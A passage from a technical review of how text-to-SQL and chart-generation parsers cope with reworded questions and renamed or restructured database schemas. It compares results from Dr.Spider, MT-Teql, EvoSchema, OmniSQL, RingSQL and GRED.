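However, some of the 22 points may have another cause. "Which teachers are aged either 32 or 33?" does not specify whether to return names or identification numbers. The gold query returns names, which most people would want, but a parser that returned the numbers would be marked wrong even though it had interpreted the question correctly. The expected output in such cases is a matter of convention, as with the paper IDs that caused problems for the parser of Suhr and colleagues.

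Two other results fit the explanation less well. Picard lost 6.3 points when synonyms replaced cues for SQL keywords, so it depended on familiar wording for more than column names. It lost only 2.5 points when an attribute implied the column, as in "worked the longest" for a column of years, but that test has just 119 questions, and Picard already did poorly on their original versions.

The largest relative loss on paraphrases, 26.9 percent, came from synonyms for values. Matching values is also word matching, but stricter, because the query has to contain the exact text in the database.

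Changes to the query itself lowered Picard's average accuracy only slightly, from 76.3 to 74.0 percent across those five tests, so it had not become robust by ignoring small but important differences. The main exception was a change in the number of results or the size of a count, where accuracy fell from 83.2 to 77.1 percent.

### Picard on altered databases

Picard's accuracy fell from 73.0 to 56.5 percent when column names were replaced with synonyms, and from 74.9 to 64.7 percent when they were replaced with abbreviations. Codex, a large language model with no training on Spider, lost less accuracy in both cases (discussed in a later section).

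Picard's check for valid names gave it some protection. When Chang and colleagues compared the same T5 model with and without the check, adding it raised relative robustness accuracy from 67.2 to 74.6 percent on synonyms and from 72.7 to 83.0 percent on abbreviations, but only from 79.0 to 82.0 percent on paraphrases. A likely reason is that a model tends to write the column name the question suggests. After a column is renamed, the old name is often invalid, so the check forces the model to use another.

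Picard did worst when the database stored the same information in a different form. Its accuracy fell from 88.7 to 43.7 percent, a loss of 45.0 points. (This is the 50.7 percent drop that the paper's summary mentions, again in relative terms.) Four examples show that the difficulty varied:

| Change to the database | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `age` becomes `birthyear` | songs of the youngest singer | Wrong: still sorts by `age` |
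| `pet_age` becomes `pet_birthyear` | type and weight of the youngest pet | Right: sorts by birth year, latest first |
| `pettype` becomes `is_dog` and `is_cat` | number of dogs that female students own | Wrong: looks for `is_dog = 'D'` |
| `name` becomes `first_name` and `last_name` | names of singers in 2014 concerts | Right: returns both columns |

Word matching can explain only part of this. In the question about dogs, Picard found the right column, whose name contains the word "dog", but wrote a letter where the column needed true or false. In the questions about age, a parser has to reverse the sort order, because the youngest has the latest birth year. Both cases require inferences like those in Spider-DK.

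Recent models show a similar difference between names and structure. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on analysing spreadsheets and other data files by writing code. Its main measure, like relative robustness accuracy, counts only tasks that a model solved before the change. Replacing a column header with a synonym did comparatively little harm. Adding rows explicitly marked as not being observations, which the models should have left out, did the most harm to every model. For seven of the eight, reorganising data across the sheets of a workbook did the next most harm.

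### Size, decoding order and value matching

Chang and colleagues used Dr.Spider to compare designs as well as parsers. They trained three sizes of T5 on Spider, without Picard's check or access to the database values.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative robustness, databases | Relative robustness, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 54.3 | 40.6 | 38.2 | 67.1 |
| T5-Large | 64.2 | 52.4 | 54.0 | 74.8 |
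| T5-3B | 69.2 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 |

Larger models were more accurate and kept more of their correct answers, but the benefit shrank with each increase in size. On reworded questions, T5-3B was only 1.2 points more robust than T5-Large.

Most parsers of the time built a query from the top down, choosing the overall structure first and filling in the columns later. Rubin and Berant (2020) reversed this order in *SmBoP*, which starts with the smallest parts, such as single columns and values, and combines the best ones into larger and larger pieces. They argue that one advantage is that each piece means something by itself, unlike a partial query built from the top down.

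Chang and colleagues compared SmBoP with GRAPPA, a top-down parser that reads the question and schema with the same network as SmBoP. By exact match, SmBoP's relative robustness accuracy was 12.1 points higher on altered databases, and GRAPPA's was 2.7 points higher on reworded questions. They suggest that starting with the columns, as SmBoP does, teaches a parser to match them better to the question, while starting with the query's structure, as GRAPPA does, helps when the question is reworded.

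The separate scores give little support to the first half of that explanation. All figures are relative robustness accuracy by exact match, in percent.

| Change to the database | GRAPPA (top down) | SmBoP (bottom up) |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for column names | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Abbreviated column names | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| Same information in another form | 5.5 | 38.1 |

Nearly all of SmBoP's advantage comes from the last row, which has 382 examples. If decoding order improved the alignment of words with columns, it should have made a clear difference on renamed columns too, but it made almost none. RAT-SQL, which also decodes from the top down, scored 6.5 percent in the last test, so the order may matter there. But GRAPPA is a version of RAT-SQL, and the two could share some other weakness.

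The third comparison tested value matching, which Lin and colleagues introduced with BRIDGE. Picard's version of T5 also uses it, listing next to each column any of its values that occur in the question. Chang and colleagues tested T5-3B with and without value matching, leaving out Picard's check both times.

| Change to the question | Measure | Without value matching | With value matching |
|---|---|---|---|
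| Column implied by a value | execution | 68.7 | 78.1 |
| Synonym for a value | execution | 52.5 | 63.7 |
| Synonym for a value | exact match | 67.2 | 66.2 |
| Column implied by phrasing | execution | 74.5 | 71.9 |
| Column implied by phrasing | exact match | 72.3 | 65.3 |

These figures are relative robustness accuracy in percent. Value matching helped in the cases Lin and colleagues designed it for, where a value is the only clue to its column. It also gives the parser the database's spelling of a value, which matters for execution accuracy.

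Exact match ignores values, so it shows whether the parser still chose the right columns. It fell by 1 point on synonyms for values, and Chang and colleagues conclude that the parser had come to rely on the matches and did worse when they failed. That result alone is weak evidence, since 1 point here is only about three questions. The 7-point fall on columns implied by phrasing is better evidence. Value matching raised exact-match accuracy on the original versions of those questions from 73.6 to 79.6 percent, but accuracy on the paraphrases fell from 55.3 to 54.4 percent.

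## Training on reworded questions and altered databases, 2021 to 2025

Gan and colleagues had trained parsers on synonyms, and Pi and colleagues on altered tables. Other researchers tried to cover many kinds of change at once. A parser trained on enough variety might stop depending on words shared by the question and the database, or it might learn only the variations it has seen and fail on others.

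### Testing parsers without gold queries

Ma and Wang (2022), in *MT-Teql*, used a software engineering method called *metamorphic testing*, which can find errors even when the right answers are unknown. For example, checking a sine function's output for a random number x would require knowing the sine of x. But sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), so a programmer can run the function on both inputs and compare the results. If they differ, the function has a bug.

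Ma and Wang test a parser by making a change that should not affect its query, such as putting "tell me" in front of a question. If the parser then writes a different query, they count a defect. They checked 500 defects by hand and found none in which the two queries were equivalent. The test can still miss errors, because a parser that writes the same wrong query both times passes.

Twelve kinds of change to Spider's development set expanded it from 1,034 examples to 62,430. The last column below is the share of altered inputs that changed a parser's query, averaged over nine parsers.

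| Change | Altered inputs | Queries that changed (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening phrase added ("tell me what is…") | 6,370 | 5.5 |
| Opening phrase removed | 199 | 6.4 |
| Opening phrase replaced | 8,266 | 4.9 |
| Word for a calculation replaced ("number of" becomes "amount of") | 639 | 21.1 |
| Unused column moved to a new table | 8,707 | 3.3 |
| Two linked tables combined | 2,018 | 5.2 |
| Declared link between tables removed | 3,697 | 4.2 |
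| Tables listed in another order | 2,575 | 1.7 |
| Columns listed in another order | 6,675 | 0.8 |
| Unused column removed | 8,707 | 2.1 |
| Unused column renamed | 11,775 | 1.2 |
| Column added | 2,802 | 1.2 |

Ma and Wang report 15,433 defects in total, though their average of 1,908 per parser would imply about 17,200. Either way, roughly 3 percent of the altered inputs changed a parser's query. The average for the eight schema changes was 2.5 percent. (Chang and colleagues cite this figure as a loss of accuracy, but it is the share of queries that changed.)

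The schema changes did little harm partly because they avoided the columns used in the gold queries. For the question about ferries based in Oban, the program could rename `capacity` but not `home_port`, which the gold query uses. This let Ma and Wang keep every gold query unchanged, but it also left out the case in which a parser loses the word it needs. When ADVETA renamed the needed columns, parsers' scores fell by about 32 points on average.

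Some of the defects came from changes to words other than column names. One parser correctly returned countries when a question began "show countries where a singer…", but returned song titles when it began "let me know countries where a singer…", even though "countries" still matched the right column. Another parser counted pets when asked for "the number of pets" but listed their weights when asked for "the amount of pets". Parsers depended on familiar wording in general, as Picard did in Dr.Spider when synonyms replaced the words that signal SQL keywords.

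Ma and Wang then altered Spider's training set in the same 12 ways and retrained two parsers, IRNet and SyntaxSQLNet. In most runs, they added as many altered examples as there were originals. The share of queries that changed fell by 46.5 percent on average. For IRNet, it fell from 4.0 to about 2 percent overall, and from 37.8 to between 10 and 17 percent when the word for a calculation changed. Average accuracy on Spider fell by 0.6 points.

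More training data did not always make parsers more consistent. SyntaxSQLNet came with extra training examples that a program had generated from templates. These raised its accuracy from 22.4 to 25.8 percent, but the share of changed queries also rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 percent.

The retraining test used databases that were new to the parsers, but the parsers had already seen the same kinds of change in training. The substitutes for calculation words came from the same short list in training and testing. The results show that a parser can learn to ignore "tell me", but not how it would handle a rewording that the program cannot produce.

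### Rewriting Spider's questions with a language model

Saparina and Lapata wanted training questions that sounded more like those of ordinary users. They distinguish three kinds of question by what the user seems to know:

- Some questions follow the query step by step. They name the columns and also mention operations such as adding up values or selecting rows.
- Some name the tables and columns but otherwise just describe what the user wants.
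- Some do neither, like the question about how long Rylan Goodwin's lesson lasted.

Spider has many questions of the first two kinds, so Saparina and Lapata used ChatGPT to produce more of the third. They gave it each training question with one of seven instructions, but without the schema or the query. Some instructions were to simplify the question or hide unnecessary details. Others were to use synonyms or simpler words, paraphrase the question, or ask it in a different way. One included examples of bolder rewrites, such as turning "Which cities have the largest population?" into "Where do most people live?"

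This produced 7,962 new questions, more than doubling the training set, for about $7.50. In a sample of 100, six had the wrong meaning. One published rewrite that looks faulty is "Is there a membership card that is valid for both Hartford and Waterbury residents?" The original asked for the membership card that members in both places hold, but the rewrite calls for a yes or no answer.

They trained the parsers T5-3B, Picard and RESDSQL with and without the new questions. RESDSQL picks out the relevant tables and columns before it writes a query. The table gives execution accuracy in percent, before and after adding the questions.

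| Test set | T5-3B | Picard | RESDSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (development set) | 74.4 → 75.3 | 79.3 → 79.3 | 84.1 → 84.0 |
| Spider-Syn | 62.4 → 70.8 | 69.8 → 72.8 | 76.9 → 79.2 |
| Dr.Spider, all reworded questions | 58.9 → 63.2 | 65.0 → 68.3 | 69.3 → 72.5 |
| GeoQuery | 54.4 → 60.4 | 56.6 → 62.6 | 56.6 → 59.3 |
| KaggleDBQA | 27.3 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 32.7 | 31.8 → 34.1 |

The gains are consistent but modest, and some were measured on few questions. GeoQuery's test set has 182 questions, so T5-3B's gain of 6 points is 11 questions. On a separate set of GeoQuery questions, RESDSQL lost 5.6 points. Most of the gain for T5-3B and Picard on KaggleDBQA came from one of the benchmark's eight databases.

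The separate scores for Dr.Spider show more clearly what the parsers had learned.

| Change | T5-3B | Picard | RESDSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column implied by phrasing | 61.7 → 70.5 | 64.9 → 73.1 | 63.9 → 76.3 |
| Column replaced by a synonym in the question | 51.3 → 54.2 | 57.2 → 59.7 | 63.1 → 66.1 |
| Column implied by a value | 58.6 → 58.9 | 69.4 → 70.4 | 76.6 → 77.6 |
| Sentence structure only | 73.1 → 72.7 | 78.3 → 77.6 | 79.0 → 80.2 |
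| Column renamed in the database | 46.9 → 52.8 | 56.5 → 61.9 | 68.3 → 70.4 |

The gains were by far the largest on questions such as "which teachers", where the phrasing implies that the user wants names. ChatGPT had written many questions of this type. For example, it changed "What are the names of body builders whose total score is higher than 300?" to "Who are the body builders with a score over 300?" A parser can learn from such pairs that "who" and "which" usually call for a name, a rule that works in almost any database. No such rule exists for column synonyms, where the gains were about 3 points.

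The last row is the best evidence that the training also helped with changes it did not include. None of the new questions came with a renamed column, yet all three parsers improved on renamed columns. Rewording a question and renaming a column both remove a match between the question and the schema, so practice with one could plausibly help with the other. The benefit did not extend to databases that store the same facts in a different form, where Picard fell from 43.7 to 37.2 percent.

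Saparina and Lapata also compared their questions with other additions of about the same size, including the synonym questions from Spider-Syn. All the scores below are for T5-3B.

| Questions added to Spider | Dr.Spider, reworded questions | GeoQuery | KaggleDBQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 54.4 | 27.3 |
| Spider-Syn's training questions | 59.2 | 49.5 | 27.0 |
| Ma and Wang's question changes | 62.0 | 47.8 | 29.2 |
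| ChatGPT, one instruction | 60.4 | 40.7 | 29.2 |
| ChatGPT, all seven instructions | 63.2 | 60.4 | 30.3 |

Training on Spider-Syn's questions had worked well on Spider-Syn, but here it barely helped with Dr.Spider's reworded questions and lowered the GeoQuery score by 5 points. Training on a narrow set of changes apparently did not prepare the parser for questions other people had written for other purposes. Using all seven instructions worked much better on GeoQuery than using one, which supports training on varied rewordings. The other tests support it less. A parser trained on questions from only the two instructions that asked for synonyms or simpler words scored 62.9 percent on Dr.Spider, nearly as high as with the full set, and 31.2 percent on KaggleDBQA, higher than with the full set.

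### Ten changes to BIRD's databases

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *EvoSchema*, kept BIRD's questions fixed and altered its databases. They added, removed, renamed, split and merged columns and tables. Unlike Ma and Wang, they also changed the parts that a query needs. For example, if someone moved the ferry database's two port columns to their own table, the question about Oban would stay the same, but its gold query would have to use the new table.

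GPT-3.5 suggested most of the new names, and GPT-4 split and merged the tables and revised the affected gold queries. About 30 percent of the split and merged tables were low quality, so five annotators corrected those in the test set, but nobody checked the training set.

The researchers trained four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in one version that saw only the original schemas and another that also saw the altered ones. One measure was whether a query uses the right tables. Precision is the share of the tables in the query that belong there, and recall is the share of the needed tables that the query includes. The table score combines the two:

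F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The results below are for Code Llama, a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4, which had no extra training. F1 is out of 100, and execution accuracy is a percentage.

| Change to the database | Table F1, original schemas only | Table F1, altered schemas too | Execution accuracy, original schemas only | Execution accuracy, altered schemas too | GPT-4 execution accuracy |
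|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 90.4 | 58 | 57 | 47 |
| Columns added | 89.7 | 90.3 | 57 | 55 | 46 |
| Columns removed | 89.8 | 90.2 | 59 | 57 | 47 |
| Columns renamed | 85.3 | 85.1 | 54 | 52 | 45 |
| Columns split | 83.8 | 89.2 | 41 | 62 | 46 |
| Columns merged | 88.7 | 87.2 | 70 | 70 | 68 |
| Tables added | 57.9 | 89.5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| Tables renamed | 88.8 | 90.3 | 56 | 55 | 47 |
| Tables split | 72.0 | 81.6 | 38 | 46 | 47 |
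| Tables merged | 85.3 | 87.0 | 43 | 45 | 45 |

Training on altered schemas raised the table score from 57.9 to 89.5 when the database contained extra tables, but it did not help when columns were renamed. After renaming, the score for choosing the right columns also barely changed, from 76.5 without the altered schemas to 76.9 with them.

The execution scores are rougher, because the researchers had to fill the altered databases with invented data and drop the questions whose gold queries no longer ran. Comparisons within a row are fair, but each row covers a slightly different set of questions. Only 37 questions involve split columns, so the gain from 41 to 62 percent on those is about eight questions.

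### Why extra tables caused so much trouble

The gain on added tables looks less impressive because the comparison model, Code Llama, was trained on questions paired with only the tables their queries needed. It could therefore do well in training by using every table in its input, and Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way tended to join all the tables, relevant or not. Real databases contain many tables that are irrelevant to a given question.

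To check this explanation, they trained Code Llama on the original schemas plus some irrelevant tables, with no other changes. Its table score on the added-tables test rose by 30 points to 88.0, compared with a gain of 32 points from training on the full set of altered schemas. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from correcting an artificial feature of the training data.

The failure came from a learned shortcut unrelated to matching words. The shortcut was easy to unlearn because the model could apply one new rule to every database, which was to leave out tables that the question doesn't need. Training with only irrelevant tables added lowered the score on split tables from 72.0 to 67.3. Training on the full set of altered schemas raised it to 81.6, so the model also learned from the other changes.

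Code Llama had less to recover after renaming, since it lost only 4 points of execution accuracy, compared with more than 16 for Picard in Dr.Spider. Some of that loss may also come from the new names themselves, because GPT-4, which had not trained on the old schemas, lost 4.9 points on its column score after renaming, while Code Llama lost 4.2. If the new names are vaguer than the old ones, training will not recover the whole loss.

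Filtering out irrelevant tables and columns first worked better on renamed columns. A system called CHESS did this with GPT-4o, a larger model, then passed the rest to the version of Code Llama trained only on original schemas. When people graded the answers to 200 questions with renamed columns, this combination got 62 percent right, compared with 57 percent for Code Llama alone, whether or not it had been trained on altered schemas. But the combination did worse on merged tables, where CHESS tended to discard too much.

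### Accuracy and stability compared with GPT-4

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their trained models are more robust than GPT-4 because they score higher on the altered databases. Code Llama averaged 56 percent across all the tests, and GPT-4 averaged 49. But a robust system loses little accuracy when something changes, and by that standard GPT-4 did at least as well. When the tables were split, its accuracy stayed at 47 percent, while the accuracy of Code Llama trained on altered schemas fell from 57 to 46.

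GPT-4's low starting score is also partly due to how the answers were marked. When people judged the answers on samples of the questions, GPT-4 got 62 percent right on the original schemas, close to Code Llama's 65. GPT-4 averaged 58 percent over all the tests, against 62 for Code Llama trained on altered schemas. Code Llama had been trained on BIRD and probably learned its conventions for which columns to return. That would help it more with automatic marking than with human judges.

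### The price of variety

Adding altered schemas increased Code Llama's training set from 9,426 examples to about 73,000, according to the published counts. Checking the split and merged tables in the test set took about 175 hours of human work, and checking the much larger training set would have taken far longer. Leaving it unchecked may explain some of the small losses on the original databases, which ranged from nothing for SQLCoder to 4 points for Llama 3. Code Llama's errors included adding unrequested conditions and omitting required ones.

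Zhang and colleagues also trained Code Llama to refuse when a needed table or column was missing, much as PRECISE had refused questions with unknown words. It then refused in about 84 percent of such cases. But it also refused nearly 8 percent of the questions on the original schemas, all of which were answerable, and its table score on those schemas fell from 90.4 to 83.0.

### Changes that the training left out

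In the clearest test of transfer in *EvoSchema*, the researchers trained Code Llama on the column changes but not the table changes. Its table score on databases with added tables was 58.9, about the same as without training on any altered schemas, so training on column changes did not help it handle extra tables. When the researchers left out the column changes instead, the column score on renamed columns fell by only 1.3 points, so even training directly on renamed columns had contributed little.

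Training on altered schemas helped Code Llama a little more when the test databases had also appeared in training. When columns were renamed, this training raised its column score by 1.6 points on those databases, compared with 0.4 on new ones. Zhang and colleagues think the model had become familiar with particular table and column names. Their explanation fits the one Pi and colleagues gave for why their repair worked better on WikiSQL than on Spider.

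A much larger training set did not close the gap either. *OmniSQL* (2025) introduced 2.5 million machine-written examples in nine styles, including vague and metaphorical ones, such as "those who have reached adulthood" for people aged 18 or over. Training on these examples, along with Spider and BIRD, raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters from 73.4 to 81.2 percent on Spider and from 63.1 to 69.7 percent on Spider-Syn, so the gap between the two grew slightly, from 10.3 to 11.5 points. Accuracy rose more, by 9.5 points, on Spider-Realistic, which removes column names from the questions without always substituting synonyms.

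One possible reason for the remaining gap is that the language models that wrote these questions were given the column names in each query, which Spider's student annotators could also see. ChatGPT, by contrast, was given only the old questions to rewrite for Saparina and Lapata.

Varied questions can also do harm if they don't match their queries. In *RingSQL*, Sterbentz, Cushing and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its query returns the right result, so a faulty training example rewards the wrong query. Training Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples sampled from the *OmniSQL* data lowered its accuracy on Spider-Syn from 53.9 to 49.6 percent. Training it on 5,000 of Spider's own examples raised accuracy to 60.6 percent, although Spider's questions varied much less in grammar. But Spider's examples had an advantage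 because they resemble Spider-Syn's questions.

Sterbentz and colleagues filled in templates so that each question started out matching its query, then had a language model rephrase the questions to try to add variety without losing accuracy. After training on 5,000 of these examples, Llama 3.2 scored 57.6 percent on Spider-Syn, and the gap between its Spider and Spider-Syn scores narrowed from 10.4 to 7.9 points. The gap narrowed by 0.8 to 1.8 points for the other three models they trained.

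## Retrieved examples and described columns: the case of chart queries, 2024

Most of the repairs so far changed the parser through training. Another approach leaves a large language model unchanged and adds solved examples or notes about the database to its prompt. *Retrieval-augmented generation* finds such material for each request and adds it to the prompt. Lu, Song and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-Visualization Translation against Lexical and Phrasal Variability* that existing chart systems failed when requests were reworded or columns renamed, then tried this method on requests for charts.

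A chart system has to decide how to draw the data as well as which data to fetch. Many such systems write a query that looks like SQL with a chart type in front, and other software turns it into a drawing. For the ferries, it might be:

```
Visualize BAR SELECT name, capacity FROM ferries
```

The standard benchmark, nvBench, has 25,750 requests for 7,247 charts, according to *VisEval* (2024), a later chart benchmark. A program generated nvBench from Spider, and its requests usually name their columns too. For example, one request, for "the change of salary over hire_date", keeps the underscore from the column name.

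### nvBench-Rob

Lu and colleagues split nvBench at random and altered one part, which had 1,182 pairs of requests and charts over 104 databases. The resulting dataset, nvBench-Rob, has three versions: one with reworded requests, one with renamed columns and one with both.

ChatGPT first drafted the changes. It restructured the requests and replaced most of their nouns with synonyms. For each column to be renamed, the researchers gave it the database, table and column names and the data type. It often failed on abbreviations, such as `HH_ID` in a table called `happy_hour`, so the researchers went through the whole dataset and corrected it by hand.

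Some of the rewordings are loose. The request about salaries became one for "a histogram" of wages by date of hire, but the expected answer was still a bar chart. A histogram shows how many values fall into each range. The mismatch probably had little effect on the scores, since the three trained models that the researchers tested chose the right chart type at least 91 percent of the time.

Two of those models, Seq2Vis and Transformer, translate a request directly into a query. RGVisNet, the best chart system at the time, looks up a similar query in a collection and revises it. The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent.

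| Model | Original nvBench | Requests reworded | Columns renamed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Vis | 79.7 | 34.5 | 14.6 | 5.5 |
| Transformer | 68.7 | 36.0 | 29.6 | 12.8 |
| RGVisNet | 85.2 | 45.9 | 44.9 | 24.8 |

RGVisNet lost about 40 points when either the wording or the column names changed, and about 60 when both did. With both changed, it put the right data on the axes in 34.1 percent of cases, though it still chose the right chart type in 96.8 percent.

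### Word matching or memorised schemas?

Lu and colleagues blame word matching for the models' failures, but their random split of the data allows another explanation. Most of the test databases also appeared in the training data, whereas Spider's split had kept them out. A model could therefore have memorised each database's column names and ignored the schema in its input.

Some of the errors look like memorisation but may be copying. One request asks for "the department_id by first name" from a database whose columns are now called `Dept_ID` and `Fname`. RGVisNet and Transformer both wrote `DEPARTMENT_ID` and `FIRST_NAME`, which no longer existed, so no chart appeared. The request still contains the old names, so the models may have copied them from there, much as a T5 model had invented `cell_phone`. RGVisNet could also have copied them from the query it looked up.

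In a clearer case, the column `ACC_Percent` became `percentage_of_ACC`, and the researchers say that the reworded requests no longer name the columns explicitly. RGVisNet still wrote `ACC_Percent`. If the old name was in neither the request nor the schema, it must have come from the training data, either memorized or looked up. Seq2Vis made a worse error on the department request, taking its data from a table called `dogs`.

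The scores offer a second way to separate the explanations. A match between a question and a column breaks if either changes, so a system that relied only on matching should do about equally badly in both tests. A memorised schema still helps when only the request is reworded, but misleads the system when the columns are renamed. RGVisNet lost about the same amount in both tests. Seq2Vis lost 45 points on reworded requests and 65 on renamed columns, and Transformer lost 33 and 39.

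Small networks like these can also do badly because a new column name contains words they never saw in training. For a longer version of the paper, presented at a 2025 data engineering conference, Lu and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on nvBench. The model lost about 19 points on reworded requests and about 41 on renamed columns. Memorised schemas would explain the larger loss on renamed columns better than word matching would.

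It isn't proof, because the two changes may not be equally severe. The parser ETA also lost about twice as much on ADVETA's renamed columns as on Spider-Syn's reworded questions, and it could not have memorised those databases. A better test would rename columns in databases the models had never seen. Both explanations probably apply, and the 60-point fall does not measure word matching alone.

### GRED's three steps

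GRED, the researchers' own system, sends a series of prompts to GPT-3.5, a large language model that they did not train further. Beforehand, an embedding model converts every request and query in the training data into a vector, so that similar texts can be found by comparing vectors. GPT-3.5 also writes a short description of each table and column in the test databases in advance. For `Dept_ID` in a table of past jobs, it wrote "Identifier of the department during the job role." It is given only the schema, so its descriptions can spell out names but cannot add facts about the data.

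Lu and colleagues follow one request through the system. It asks for a bar chart of the average manager ID for each job. The chart should cover employees who earn between 8,000 and 12,000 and who either have a commission or work outside department 40. (Averaging ID numbers makes no sense, but a program chose what to plot.)

1. GRED finds the training requests most similar to the new one and gives them to GPT-3.5 with their queries. GPT-3.5 then drafts a query for the new request.
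2. GRED finds the training queries most similar to the draft. GPT-3.5 rewrites the draft in their style, with instructions to leave the column names alone.
3. GPT-3.5 receives the draft, the current schema and the descriptions. It replaces any column names that don't exist in the database.

The conditions in the query change as follows:

| After step | Salary | Commission | Department |
|---|---|---|---|
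| 1 | `salary BETWEEN 8000 AND 12000` | `commission_pct IS NOT NULL` | `department_id <> 40` |
| 2 | `salary BETWEEN 8000 AND 12000` | `commission_pct != "null"` | `department_id != 40` |
| 3 | `wage BETWEEN 8000 AND 12000` | `COMMISSION_PCT != "null"` | `Dept_ID != 40` |

The draft uses old names because the retrieved examples do. They all come from nvBench's unaltered training data, and the most similar request is often about the same database before its columns were renamed. In this case, GRED retrieved an almost identical request about the same employees, with a query that used `salary` and `department_id`. A company that kept a log of past queries and then renamed some columns would have the same problem.

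The second step is mostly about scoring. Both ways of writing the commission condition exclude employees with no commission on record, unless the column contains the word "null" as text. But exact-match scoring accepts only the version in the gold query.

In the third step, Lu and colleagues left the user's request out of GPT-3.5's input because the model might itself rely on matching words, and treat a wrong column name as correct if it matched a word in the request.

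The finished query also has a flaw that none of the steps addresses. SQL applies AND before OR, and the query has no brackets around the last two conditions, so it includes everyone outside department 40, whatever they earn. The retrieved example has the same structure. Its wording was ambiguous enough to allow that structure, but the new request's wording is not, so a system that copies a solved example can end up answering a slightly different question.

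### What each step contributed

Lu and colleagues tested GRED with some of its steps removed. The text of their 2024 paper gives higher scores for the full system (61.7, 63.5 and 57.2 percent) than its tables do. The figures below are from the tables, which match the longer version of the paper.

| System | Requests reworded | Columns renamed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGVisNet | 45.9 | 44.9 | 24.8 |
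| GRED, step 1 only | 62.8 | 42.1 | 36.5 |
| GRED, steps 1 and 2 | 61.7 | 42.5 | 38.6 |
| GRED, steps 1 and 3 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 51.9 |
| GRED, all steps | 60.0 | 61.9 | 54.9 |

On reworded requests, the first step alone did better than the full system. On renamed columns, it did slightly worse than RGVisNet, as one would expect if the examples were steering GPT-3.5 towards old names. Adding the third step raised accuracy on renamed columns by 20 points. It lowered accuracy by nearly 2 points on reworded requests, where the columns had kept their names and the step had little to correct.

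The second step made much less difference. It lowered accuracy by about 1 point on reworded requests and raised it by 2 or 3 when both the request and the columns had changed.

Most of GRED's remaining errors are in data handling, such as filters and sorting. When both the wording and the column names changed, it got the axes right in 81.5 percent of cases but the other data handling right in only 58.5 percent.

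This stability came with lower accuracy on unaltered data. The losses reported in the longer version imply that GRED scored about 68.7 percent on the original nvBench, well below RGVisNet's 85.2. It lost only 9 points on reworded requests and 7 on renamed columns.

The third step also misses some errors, because it replaces only column names that don't exist. Suppose an administrator renames `home_port` to `base`, and the draft query uses `last_port` instead. That column exists, so GRED would leave it in place and chart the wrong port.

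### How much was due to retrieval?

The 2024 paper compared GPT-3.5 with much smaller trained networks, and every version of GRED used retrieval. Its results therefore can't show whether GRED did better because of the retrieved examples or because GPT-3.5 was a stronger model. Lu and colleagues added several comparisons in the longer version:

| System | Requests reworded | Columns renamed | Both |
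|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a few examples | 22.2 | 17.3 | 17.2 |
| Prompt4Vis | 17.5 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| GRED's first step, then correction from execution results | 41.3 | 45.4 | 40.0 |
| GRED with Qwen-plus | 53.5 | 55.8 | 49.2 |
| GRED with GPT-3.5 | 60.0 | 61.9 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B trained on nvBench | 71.9 | 49.4 | 41.4 |

Neither a strong language model nor careful selection of examples was enough to handle reworded requests. The model scored 22.2 percent with a few examples in the prompt, while GRED's first step scored 62.8 percent. Prompt4Vis, which selects examples and filters the schema before a language model writes the query, had scored 70.7 percent on the original nvBench but did worst on this test.

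When columns were renamed, correcting a draft query using column descriptions reached 62.1 percent, compared with 45.4 percent for running the same kind of draft and correcting it from the result. A system can learn from an error message that `salary` doesn't exist, but not what `wage` contains.

The 40-point advantage of retrieval on reworded requests is probably inflated, partly because nvBench has between three and four requests for each chart. A random split can therefore put one wording in the test data and another in the training data. Retrieval may then find the answer itself, as it nearly did in the salary example. A user with a new request would not have that help.

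Exact match rewards a system for writing queries the way the benchmark does. In *Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that GPT-4 without examples scored 22.1 percent on Spider by exact match and 72.3 percent by execution. With nine examples in the prompt, it scored 72.8 and 83.4 percent. Exact match rose by 51 points and execution accuracy by only 11, so most of the gain in exact match came from copying the benchmark's style.

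Exact match is an even harsher measure for charts, because several designs may suit the same request. *VisEval* lists faults in nvBench. For example, the expected answer to "Show the number of male and female assistant professors" is a pie chart, although the request doesn't mention one, so a bar chart would count as wrong.

The trained Llama model beat GRED by 12 points on reworded requests but lost to it by 12 or 13 points on the other two sets. For a database that never changes, training a small model on past requests may be the better choice. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, but *LLM NL2SQL Robustness* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that much newer models still lose accuracy on some reworded database questions.

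### Hiding the schema's words before comparing questions

GRED compares whole requests, including column names and values. This favours examples on the same topic, which is useful when the training data covers the same database. For a new database, an example about another subject may be more useful if its query has the right structure. For example, the query for "Which singers have France as their home country?" has the same structure as the one for ferries based in Oban.

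Gao and colleagues tested a way to find such examples, which they took from earlier work. It hides the words for tables, columns and values before comparing questions. Both of the questions above then become:

```
Which ___ have ___ as their ___?
```

Their own system, DAIL-SQL, also uses another parser to draft a query, then prioritizes examples whose gold queries resemble the draft, much as GRED does in its second step. The table gives execution accuracy on Spider with three examples in the prompt.

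| How the examples were chosen | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 72.3 | 74.4 |
| At random | 79.4 | 73.6 |
| Similar questions | 79.2 | 74.7 |
| Similar questions, schema words hidden | 81.5 | 77.3 |
| Schema words hidden, and similar queries | 81.7 | 77.8 |

For GPT-4, choosing examples with similar questions was no better than choosing them at random until the schema's words were hidden. Hiding those words added about 2 points for GPT-4 and nearly 3 for GPT-3.5.

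But DAIL-SQL finds the words to hide with the same kind of string matching that RAT-SQL used. If someone asks which ferries have Oban "as their base", nothing in the schema matches "base", so the word stays in the question and affects which examples the system retrieves. A missed match should do less damage than in RAT-SQL, because it leads to a less suitable example rather than directly to a wrong column.

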